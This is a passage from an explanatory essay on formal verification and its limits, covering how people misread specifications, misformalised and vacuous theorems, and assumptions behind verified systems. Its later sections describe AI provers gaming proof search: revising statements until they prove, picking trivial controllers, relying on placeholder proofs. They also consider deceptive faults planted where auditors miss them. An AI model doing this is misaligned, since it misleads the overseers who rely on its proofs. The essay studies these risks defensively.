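People may also reuse a specification where its assumptions do not hold. In the last version of the SPARK example, Claude generalised the routine from multiplication to other operations. The specification assumes, without proof, that the operation is associative, meaning that (a · b) · c = a · (b · c). Subtraction is not associative, since (5 − 3) − 1 = 1 but 5 − (3 − 1) = 3. Unless someone checks the assumption, a programmer could use the routine with subtraction and lose the guarantee. If the original auditors missed a mistake in the specification, every implementation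 built to it may have the same mistake.

### How well people read formal specifications

Unlike the first three premises, the claim that a person can read a specification correctly is about people rather than documents, and for a long time hardly anyone tested it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 which claimed that people can easily interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited relevant research on human understanding, and none had asked anyone but its own researchers to interpret the specifications.

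A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. Siu and colleagues, who work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used signal temporal logic (STL), in which G[a,b] means "at every time from a to b" and F[a,b] means "at some time from a to b". Suppose that a robot on a grid has to reach a goal within 30 steps and loses if it ever comes within one space of an opponent who does not move. Somebody proposes this specification for its movements (an invented example):

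G[0,20](distance to opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,30](robot at goal)

It requires the robot to keep its distance for the first 20 steps and to reach the goal by step 30. Many plans that satisfy it win the game. But a robot that waits until step 21, walks past the opponent and then reaches the goal also satisfies it, and loses. The specification is safe only if

∀ plans p: p satisfies the specification ⇒ p wins

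so finding a plan that wins proves nothing, while finding one that satisfies the specification and loses settles the matter.

In the experiment, 62 people judged specifications of this kind for a game of capture the flag. Most came from the general public, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 cases and chose among three answers: every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan can satisfy the specification. They averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50% on average.

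Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. Some participants saw the raw formula, some an English version and some a decision tree. Many preferred the English, but it did not improve their scores, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

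The same laboratory then tried to improve the results with a teaching method. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 55 people played a game with the rules described above, where the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group answered without drawing anything. The others had to draw example routes first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", one that satisfied it and lost. For some of them, software checked that the routes satisfied the specification.

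Participants averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The control group scored 62%, people who drew routes without feedback scored 66%, and those who received feedback scored 67%, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The exercise may have failed partly because drawing three winning routes shows that a specification allows some good behaviour, which is not in dispute, and may have distracted people from looking for a bad route.

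Unlike the earlier experiment, this one found no bias towards approval, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The higher average accuracy is not evidence that people read the specifications better, because guessing correctly is easier with two possible answers than with three. Hurley and colleagues conclude that accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable for most practical uses.

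### Common misreadings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines what people get wrong in linear temporal logic, which resembles STL but counts steps and has no time limits. The researchers began the study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained temporal logic incorrectly and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students in an applied logic course, and researchers who had used temporal logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

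| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 (11 people) | 24% | 47% |

Reading was about twice as reliable as writing in every group. This favours having an AI system draft the formula and a person check it, provided that the person reads formulas at least as well as these participants did. The formulas were very short, though, and the researchers still misread about one in seven.

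Several of the common mistakes would matter in a safety proof. In linear temporal logic, "door open ⇒ motor off" applies only to the first moment of a run unless "always" is written in front of it. Many participants read formulas as if the "always" were there. An auditor who did the same could approve a pump that may run with its door open at any time after that first moment.

Many participants also misunderstood "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the students in 2021 gave at least one answer that overlooked this, and so did 9 of the 11 in 2022. If the pump's world model includes "the alarm sounds until a nurse comes", this formally means that a nurse always comes, so the proof would not cover an alarm that nobody answers.

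Another formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Some participants translated this as "the light blinks forever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula.

Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter on Z, an older specification language. Trained computer scientists fell back on the shortcuts of everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned things from the real world. Auditors of safety specifications face this risk all the time, because words like "dose" and "patient" already have meanings for them that may differ from the formal definitions. In Vinter's experiments, years of experience with formal methods predicted correct reading better than the type of training did.

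### Assertions in a familiar language

Few people use temporal logic, which could explain these results. A newer experiment avoids this problem by testing programmers on Python. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues gave 86 programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, short functions with English descriptions. Each function came with an AI-written postcondition, a line of Python that is supposed to hold for every result the function returns. The programmers had to decide whether the postcondition was correct.

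The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programmers who spotted a wrong postcondition took about 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. Neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions made a measurable difference. English explanations did not help overall, and those that left out part of the condition made people more confident than no explanation did.

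The hardest example involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The faulty postcondition rejects this result because it counts the repeated 1 in the first list twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

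A prover would have caught this mistake if the function had already been written, since a function can't be proved to meet a condition it violates. Kaufman and colleagues counted a postcondition as incorrect only if it rejects a right answer. In a safety proof, it is more dangerous for a condition to accept wrong answers, because then the proof can succeed. Both postconditions in the example, including the one the study counts as correct, have this weakness, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy them for any two input lists. An AI system that wrote the function to fit either condition could supply a valid proof for a useless program.

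The programmers also rated how completely each condition described the function. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) with an independent measure of how many bugs the condition would catch. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but that sense is too weak to rely on for a medical device.

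Using several reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer misses a faulty condition with probability 0.51, the average in this experiment, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that five of them all miss it is

0.51⁵ ≈ 0.03

For the condition about common elements, which 90% of people missed, it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Some mistakes are hard for nearly everyone, and extra readers with the same habits will mostly repeat them.

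### When the audit is easier, and for whom

None of these experiments measured how well the same people would have judged the code. Someone who misjudges a third of the specifications for a robot might misjudge even more of the programs that steer it, so low scores do not show that hospitals should go back to reading code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which AI models and software engineers would read five specifications, including access rules for a network router. But the experiment would compare Lean with another formal language rather than with ordinary code, and it has no results yet.

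The participants also had less time and knowledge than real auditors would. In the experiments by Hurley and colleagues and by Kaufman and colleagues, they averaged roughly two to four minutes per question on material that was new to them. For similar reasons, Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to working robots. The hospital's auditors could spend days on one formula and would know how nurses use the pump. The experiments still give them reason to distrust first impressions and their own confidence, and to spend the time looking for a harmful run that the formula permits.

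A specification is clearly easier to audit when the reader is a mathematician who knows Lean and the specification is a famous theorem stated with Mathlib's definitions. Buzzard says that any such reader would notice the slip with zero in the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For software, the best case is a limit on a measurable quantity, read by an engineer who is fluent in the formal language and works with someone who knows what the limit is for. The advantage grows with the size of the program, because two people can read a page of definitions several times, but nobody can realistically read a million lines of code.

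A complete specification of a system's behaviour, such as seL4's, is modestly easier to audit than the implementation, and the advantage depends on reuse. An experienced C programmer who has to judge a single version and does not know Isabelle would probably do better to read the C. Even specialists find long formulas difficult. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations from a driving standard into STL. The people who did the translation have a background in logic, and they still relied on a tool that displays examples of what a formula allows.

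A short specification doesn't help a clinician who reads neither code nor formulas, but clinicians can judge examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for people who know what behaviour they want but cannot express it in temporal logic. They label example runs as acceptable or not, and the software discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. Someone could similarly show a clinician at the hospital a run in which the pump delivers 10 mg in one minute and nothing for the next 59. The theorem about the pump permits this run because the total for any 60 minutes is still 10 mg, but the clinician might well call it an overdose.

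## How can a valid proof establish the wrong theorem?

A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not match the claim or need behind it. If the clinicians object to a pump that delivers 10 mg in one minute, the hospital's theorem is a misformalisation, even though its proof is valid.

Let N be the property the hospital needs and T the theorem it receives. A proof of T gives the hospital what it needs only if

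T ⇒ N

A false T has no valid proof, so the attempt to prove it will fail and somebody may look for the reason. But if T is true and does not imply N, the proof can succeed, and kernels and independent checkers will not detect the problem.

### Clock hours and units

Suppose that whoever formalises the dose limit takes "any 60-minute period" to mean any hour on the clock. If the pump first started exactly on the hour, the theorem becomes

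∀ r ∈ Runs(C), ∀ k ∈ ℕ: D(r, 60k + 60) − D(r, 60k) ≤ 10

The periods must now begin at minute 0, 60, 120 and so on. A controller can satisfy this by counting motor steps and resetting the count every hour. It could then deliver 10 mg at 9:59 and another 10 mg just after 10:00, giving the patient 20 mg in about a minute. The faulty theorem still guarantees that the patient never receives more than 20 mg in an hour, twice the intended limit, because a 60-minute period overlaps at most two clock hours.

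The original controller, which looks back over the preceding 60 minutes, satisfies both versions of the theorem, so testing it would not reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody replaces the controller with a simpler one and relies on the old specification to keep patients safe.

Units are set in the definitions, so a reader who checks only the formula can miss a wrong unit. The hospital wants D to be in milligrams. If the definition adds up millilitres instead, and the syringe holds 5 mg in each millilitre (an invented figure), a limit of 10 permits 50 mg. If the definition counts time in seconds instead of minutes, t + 60 is one minute after t, so the pump may deliver 10 mg every minute, or 600 mg an hour.

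### Theorems that are true whatever the pump does

An engineer might prefer to express the limit as an allowance that never falls below zero. The limit of 10 mg is 100 motor steps, so if s is the number of steps in some 60-minute period, the requirement is

100 − s ≥ 0

For ordinary numbers, this means the same as s ≤ 100. But s counts steps, so in Lean it would probably be a natural number. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction stops at 0. If the motor makes 250 steps, 100 − 250 is 0, and the requirement holds. It holds for every s, so the proof takes one line and uses no facts about the controller.

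*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) mentions two similar conventions. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does integrating a function that cannot be integrated. Suppose the hospital also limits the delivery rate, the dose divided by the time taken, and the log records times in whole minutes. If the pump starts and finishes delivering 10 mg within the same logged minute, the recorded time is 0, so the formal rate is 10/0 = 0 and the delivery meets the limit however fast it was.

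A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its conclusion says nothing or because its assumptions can never hold. AI systems sometimes write empty conclusions when people ask them to translate mathematics into Lean. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalised problems in graduate algebra, lists such patterns. Some statements end in the bare conclusion "True". Others claim that an object exists without requiring anything of it. The pump could have a less obvious theorem of this kind:

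∃ L, ∀ r ∈ Runs(C), ∀ t ≥ 0: D(r, t + 60) − D(r, t) ≤ L

In words, there is some hourly limit L that the pump never exceeds. This is true of any pump whose motor has a top speed.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, because each may be reasonable by itself. Suppose one engineer adds a condition to the definition of a run that the controller's log is empty when the pump first starts, and another adds that the log always contains the time of the latest motor step. At minute 0, the log would have to be empty and also contain an entry. No history of the pump meets both conditions, so Runs(C) is the empty set, and any claim about every run in it is automatically true. The kernel would accept a proof that the pump never delivers more than 10 mg in an hour, and also a proof that it always delivers at least 1,000 mg.

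If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Suppose that A and not-A both hold, and let Q be any statement. Then "A or Q" holds because A does, and since not-A also holds, Q must be true. The contradictory assumptions do not appear in Lean's list of axioms, because they are part of the theorem statement.

This has happened in practice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI-assisted formalisation of a published formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Physicists use these functions to describe how light spreads around edges. The formal statement passed a check that translates it back into English and compares the translation with the original. A review of the proof then found that an assumption about the completeness of the list of zeros contradicted another about its order.

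Projects that take published theorems as assumptions also risk relying on publications that may be wrong. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports such a project in geometry. The researchers had an AI agent search for contradictions for several hours. It found wrong claims in two of the published sources, although it would have been hard to turn either into a formal contradiction.

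### A definition that everything satisfied

The best-documented vacuous theorem comes from kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of a gas or plasma by the motion of its particles. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes how a mathematician directed an AI system that wrote about a month's worth of Lean proofs.

The central definition specifies what counts as a solution of the Vlasov equation, which describes a very large number of interacting particles. A solution must satisfy an equation for every test function, meaning a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region. But the Lean code used a symbol for "smooth" that an earlier change to Mathlib had redefined to mean "analytic", which is much stricter. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine its values everywhere, so an analytic function that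 is zero outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere.

The only remaining test function was therefore the zero function, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0. Everything counted as a solution, so a theorem that the particles' distribution solves the equation was trivially true. The code compiled, and Lean's list of axioms could not have revealed the problem. A person reading the definition found it with a thirty-second query, and the correction affected twelve places in the code.

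### Theorems that leave out a requirement

A statement can also be accurate and still cover too little, like the dose limit, which a pump that never runs its motor satisfies.

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a function called `inc` that should add 1 to a number but subtracts 1 instead. The function is provably correct if its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

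The same article discusses a more realistic case. Its writer collects verified versions of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a chosen length. For a text s and a length n, the proofs establish that

length(result) = max(n, length(s))

People use leftpad to line up text on a screen, and for plain English text this property is enough. But a Hebrew letter with vowel and accent marks counts as several characters and takes up the width of one, so the verified Lean version adds too little padding. A better property would be that the text looks aligned, but nobody has a convenient formula for that. A proof would have to deal with Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems, whose core specification has 1,243 pages. The provers chose a property that was easier to state and usually good enough, which is sensible as long as users know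 which property was proved.

### Statements that claim too much or too little

Attempting a proof exposes one group of faulty statements. The careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena is false because it allows a, b and c to be 0, so no proof of it can pass a sound checker. An AI system that tried to find one would soon prove the opposite by pointing to that case. Now suppose the author excludes 0 but mistakenly requires n to be a multiple of 4:

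∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ n ≥ 3 ∧ 4 divides n → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Mathematicians have known how to prove this statement since the 17th century. Every checker would correctly accept the proof, but Fermat's Last Theorem would remain unproved for exponents such as 5 and 7.

Whether engineers notice a wrong unit depends on whether it makes the limit too low or too high. If D counts micrograms, the limit of 10 means 0.01 mg, which is less than the motor delivers in one step. The proof then fails for any controller that delivers the drug, and the engineers will look for the cause. If D counts millilitres, the limit is too high and the proof succeeds.

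This protection is weaker when an AI system writes the controller as well as the proof. Given a limit of 0.01 mg, it can write a controller that never runs the motor, and the proof still succeeds. A failed proof attempt is also ambiguous, because the statement may be true but hard to prove. Only a proof of its negation shows that it is false.

One faulty definition can make some theorems too weak and others false. Under the definition in Miller's project, it was trivial to prove that something was a solution. But a theorem that all solutions with the same starting point are identical would have been false, since any two histories would have counted as solutions. If a definition admits too much, it becomes easier to prove that something meets it and harder to prove anything about everything that does. Proving several theorems about the same definition is therefore better evidence for it than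 proving one.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Formal Conjectures, a public repository maintained by Google DeepMind, contains Lean statements of open problems and some solved ones. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository had 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had received 511 corrections of misformalisations by then. The corrections accumulated over time, and some statements may have needed more than one, so these figures don't give the share of statements that are wrong today. They do show that even a repository whose purpose is to state problems correctly needed hundreds of corrections.

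The researchers' own project gives a clearer idea of how often experts make mistakes. They spent ten months writing formal statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal, then reviewed each statement in depth and had AI models audit them.

| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| A mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
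| A missing assumption in the published theorem, without which it is false | 7 |

22% of the formal statements still contained a mistake after careful human review. The researchers corrected these before releasing the collection, and by October nobody had found any more.

Most of the gaps in the published theorems were trivial. One theorem has an upper bound containing the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm makes the bound 0, but the number it is meant to limit is positive. Mathematicians who know the subject assume that ℓ is at least 2 without thinking about it. Readers of a hospital's requirements make unstated assumptions too, and whoever formalises the requirements has to discover them.

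Faults are also common in benchmarks, the collections of problems on which developers test AI provers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including missing assumptions and statements that are true only because their conditions can never hold.

### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom's website collects the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem had been open for about 30 years.

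It concerns sums of powers. Choose some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, as bases, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of each base.

The difficulty depends on whether the powers include d⁰ = 1. In the version that Aristotle solved they do, and a short argument is enough. Put the powers of all the bases in order of size and add them to the supply one at a time. Suppose that the powers used so far make every number from 0 up to their total, S, and that the next power is x. If dᵐ is the first unused power of a base d, the used powers of that base add up to

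1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

because dᵐ is at least x. Adding this up over all the bases and applying the condition gives S ≥ x − 1. There is then no gap between S and x, and with x in the supply the sums reach every number up to S + x. Repeating the step covers all whole numbers.

In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues posed a harder version. Each base d may use only the powers dᵏ and higher, for some k ≥ 1, and the bases must have no common factor. Without the smallest powers, S can be less than x − 1, so the argument fails.

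Bloom explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users. Erdős had asked the easier version in two little-known collections in 1997. Bloom thought that Erdős might have meant the harder one and left out a condition by mistake, but called this pure speculation. The proof is correct and answers a question that Erdős did write down, but it appears to establish nothing about the question in the original paper. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* stated the two versions separately and marked only the easier one as solved.

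Other Erdős problems have had similar trouble. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 that relied on an error in the formal statement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously settled. It settled only a variant of problem 138 and two of the three parts of problem 12. Part of problem 741 concerns "density", a word with several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

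### Why proof search favours weak statements

A mathematician who found a half-page proof for a problem open for 30 years would probably check that they had read the problem correctly. But if developers reward an AI prover whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the prover gets the same reward for an easy proof of a weak statement as for a real solution.

Large-scale search also produces a biased selection of results. Suppose that a prover attempts 1,000 formal statements of hard problems, 50 of which are too weak. It proves 80% of the weak statements and 2% of the faithful ones. (All these figures are invented.) The numbers of proofs are

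0.80 × 50 = 40 for weak statements

0.02 × 950 = 19 for faithful statements

Only 5% of the statements were faulty, but about two thirds of the 59 proofs established the wrong theorem. If a better prover proved half of the faithful statements (475), that share would drop to about 8%. The risk is greatest when the prover can barely do the real task, because success is then more likely to come from a fault in the statement.

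The theorem is more likely to end up too weak if the AI system may revise the statement. It might draft a theorem about the pump, fail to prove it, and keep changing the wording until the theorem claims little enough to be provable. The size limit in the theorem about the compression program zlib arose in a similar way, because Claude needed some bound to complete its proof, though that limit was harmless. Comparator prevents such changes by requiring a proof of the hospital's own statement, but it will accept that proof even if the statement is already too weak.

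Even when the statement is fixed, the system can still choose the controller. Under the clock-hour version of the dose limit, it can use a counter that resets to zero every hour. The correct controller needs a log of past steps that survives power cuts, and proofs about the log take more work. A search for any controller with a valid proof would probably find the counter first.

Provers also take other shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a study in which an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The list of axioms reveals that shortcut. They point out that it does not reveal a shortcut that depends on a faulty definition, because the definition changes what the theorem states, not how the system proved it.

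### Easy readings and deliberate deception

An AI system can prove the wrong theorem without trying to mislead anybody, because its search may arrive at a reading of the requirement that is easier to prove. Deception would require the system to recognise what people wanted, know that the theorem fell short of it, and present the theorem as adequate anyway.

The Erdős problems are good evidence that search finds easy readings, but they are not evidence of deception. Aristotle did not choose the easier version of problem 124, because it was working from an existing formal statement. Miller attributes the faulty definition in the kinetic-theory project to human error. AI models did write the empty statements in Lean-GAP, but a model that cannot translate a problem and instead outputs something that compiles would produce the same statements without any intent to deceive. OpenAI also did not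 claim that its Lean files covered the main theorem of every paper.

These cases don't rule out deception in future, and a weak statement looks the same whatever led to it. But the cause affects where auditors should look. Ordinary search tends to produce faults that make the proof easy, so auditors may notice them through a suspiciously short proof or a motor that never runs. A deceptive author would prefer faults that auditors tend to miss, such as a wrong unit in a definition several files away from the formula.

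Training could produce faults of that sort without any intention behind them. If developers reward a system whenever human auditors approve the statements it writes, they also reward unfaithful statements whose faults the auditors overlook. In the experiment with Python assertions described earlier, programmers failed to recognise about half of the incorrect ones, so auditors who did no better would reward many mistakes.

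## What can still fail when the theorem is right?

Suppose the hospital has corrected its theorem statement. The formula covers every 60-minute period, the doses are in milligrams, and several checkers accept the proof. The theorem is still about a mathematical model of the pump, and the real pump connected to the patient may behave differently.

Write A for everything the proof assumes and S for the dose limit. The proof establishes

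A ⇒ S

so the hospital can rely on S only if A is true. If the real motor releases twice as much drug per step as the model assumes, the theorem remains true and the patient can get 20 mg in an hour.

An auditor can read some of these assumptions in the theorem statement, such as the 0.1 mg per motor step. Others appear in no formula, such as the assumption that the compiler translates the controller correctly. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be right for the conclusion to hold in practice. It includes the proof checker, whose faults an earlier section described, but most of it is outside the checker.

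### The fuzzing of lean-zip

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of how much of this matters for lean-zip, the version of the compression program zlib that Claude wrote and proved correct in Lean. The blogger had another Claude agent fuzz the program, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

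The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times. It also wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one serious memory fault in Lean's runtime and a way to crash the program through an unverified part.

The runtime is the code, written in C++, that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes of data, it reserves a block of 24 + n bytes. It calculated this size with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, then

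24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and could then copy a huge amount of data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to then. Lean's release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, record the repair. The developers also added checks so that similar overflows would crash the program instead of corrupting its memory.

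The crash came from the archive parser, which reads the contents of ZIP files. The parser took the size of an entry from the file and tried to read that much data without checking it against the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file that listed an entry size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the listed size first.

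The theorems cover compression and decompression but not the parser. An auditor who compared the theorem statements with what the program does would have noticed that nobody had proved anything about opening archives, and would have known to test the parser. Reading the statements would not have helped with the runtime fault, because every Lean program relies on the runtime and no theorem about lean-zip covers it.

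The main theorem also leaves out many inputs to the decompressor itself. It covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send any file. De Moura wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a proof "covers all inputs by construction", but that is true only of the inputs the theorem covers. A June presentation from Lean (2026) shows a newer version, in which the user chooses a maximum output size instead of the fixed limit of one gibibyte. That theorem still covers only data that lean-zip has compressed.

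The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is impressive, since zlib has had such errors for decades. But the proofs may not fully explain it. The agent attributed the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many of these errors in any Lean program, even one without a correctness theorem.

### Bugs around verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern nine years earlier. A distributed system runs on several servers at once and has to keep their data consistent even when some of them crash. The researchers examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

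| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and reported even false programs as verified |
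| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. The proofs covered these protocols, which are notoriously difficult. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

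Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the verified code's environment. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. The developers correctly replied that their guarantee holds under its stated assumptions about communication, but this did not help anyone whose data was wrong.

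Verified code can also fail by using up a resource that the proof doesn't cover. One function in Verdi collected the requests that another server had missed, calling itself once for each request. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the healthy server running it. The proof established which list the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

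Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines. A testing toolkit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs, using tests such as repeating messages and interrupting disk writes.

AI systems have since made the same sort of mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified with the SPARK prover. The software included a version of SSH, a standard for secure remote login. The prover established that the program had no run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory. But the agent had swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys, and no theorem covered that formula. The program's first encrypted exchange with OpenSSH, an independently written version of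 SSH, revealed the mistake.

The code around a checker needs the same attention. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers, but no human read the trusted parsers that prepare the input. Reviewers found a spurious proof where verified and unverified code met. Even when a verified checker reaches the right verdict, the user gets the wrong one if unverified code prints it incorrectly.

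Assumptions about how people will use the code are easy to overlook too. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and a partner called Theorem, has Claude prove that open-source libraries never crash. Each proof is about a short test program that calls the library in one particular way. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) constructed a library for which such a proof succeeds despite a serious bug. The test program opens a file, reads from it once and closes it, but other programs may read several times. If the file has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid for every file smaller than 64 megabytes, but only for programs that read once.

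### The assumptions published with seL4

The developers of seL4, the operating system core described earlier, list their assumptions in plain language in *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines for ARM processors, and a similar amount for others, are correct |
| Hardware | The machine behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
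| Hardware management | The assembly code handles the processor's caches correctly, and this has no effect on how seL4 behaves |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load seL4 correctly and put it into a consistent starting state |
| Virtual memory | The developers have identified all the conditions under which seL4's own use of memory behaves normally |
| Direct memory access | No device that writes to memory by itself, such as a disk controller, overwrites seL4 |
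| Side channels | The model includes every way in which secret information can leak (this applies only to the proof of confidentiality) |

They add two assumptions of a different kind: that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. They consider both very unlikely to fail and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the table instead.

In the entry on virtual memory, the developers admit that they proved only the conditions they had thought of. The prover could not check whether any were missing, so readers have to trust the developers' judgement. The developers also know that the assumption about side channels is false. A side channel is a way of learning a secret from something other than a program's output, often the time it takes. For example, a program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake gives the right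 answer, but it runs slightly longer when more letters at the start are correct, so an attacker can guess one letter at a time. The seL4 proof does not cover such timing channels.

A theorem about outputs alone cannot rule out a timing leak. Philipp tested the AI-written encryption code with tools that check whether its running time depends on secret data, and classed the result as validated, not proved. De Moura argues that a proof could cover timing if it used a detailed enough description of the machine. The proof would then depend on the assumption that this description is accurate.

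The table omits the compiler because, on some types of processor, an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the C code. On other types, correct compilation is still an assumption. seL4's developers also warn that they have not proved every property for every platform and configuration, so a buyer has to check which theorems apply to the system they plan to use.

AI may help shorten such lists. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system core, with the help of Claude. Their theorem is about the exact bytes the compiler produced, running on a detailed model of a computer with RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the boot code or the assembly code. The work took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and it exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

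It also exposed a bug in the official model of the processor, which was part of the trusted base. If a model is wrong, a proof can be valid for a processor that nobody makes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran short test programs on an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, and had to show in each case that

observed results ⊆ results the model allows

A single result that the model doesn't allow would reveal a mistake in it, but matching results can't prove that it has none. The disk tests also ran only on the emulator. The proof removed several assumptions about software, and the remaining assumption, about hardware, can be tested.

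### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, thinks the gap becomes far too wide once proofs are supposed to cover more than software. A prover applies rules to symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and human behaviour is even further from having one. Even with complete rules, a proof about the world would need precise data about the world's present state, which is often impossible to collect. Dickson concludes that, in the near term, proofs will give no strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

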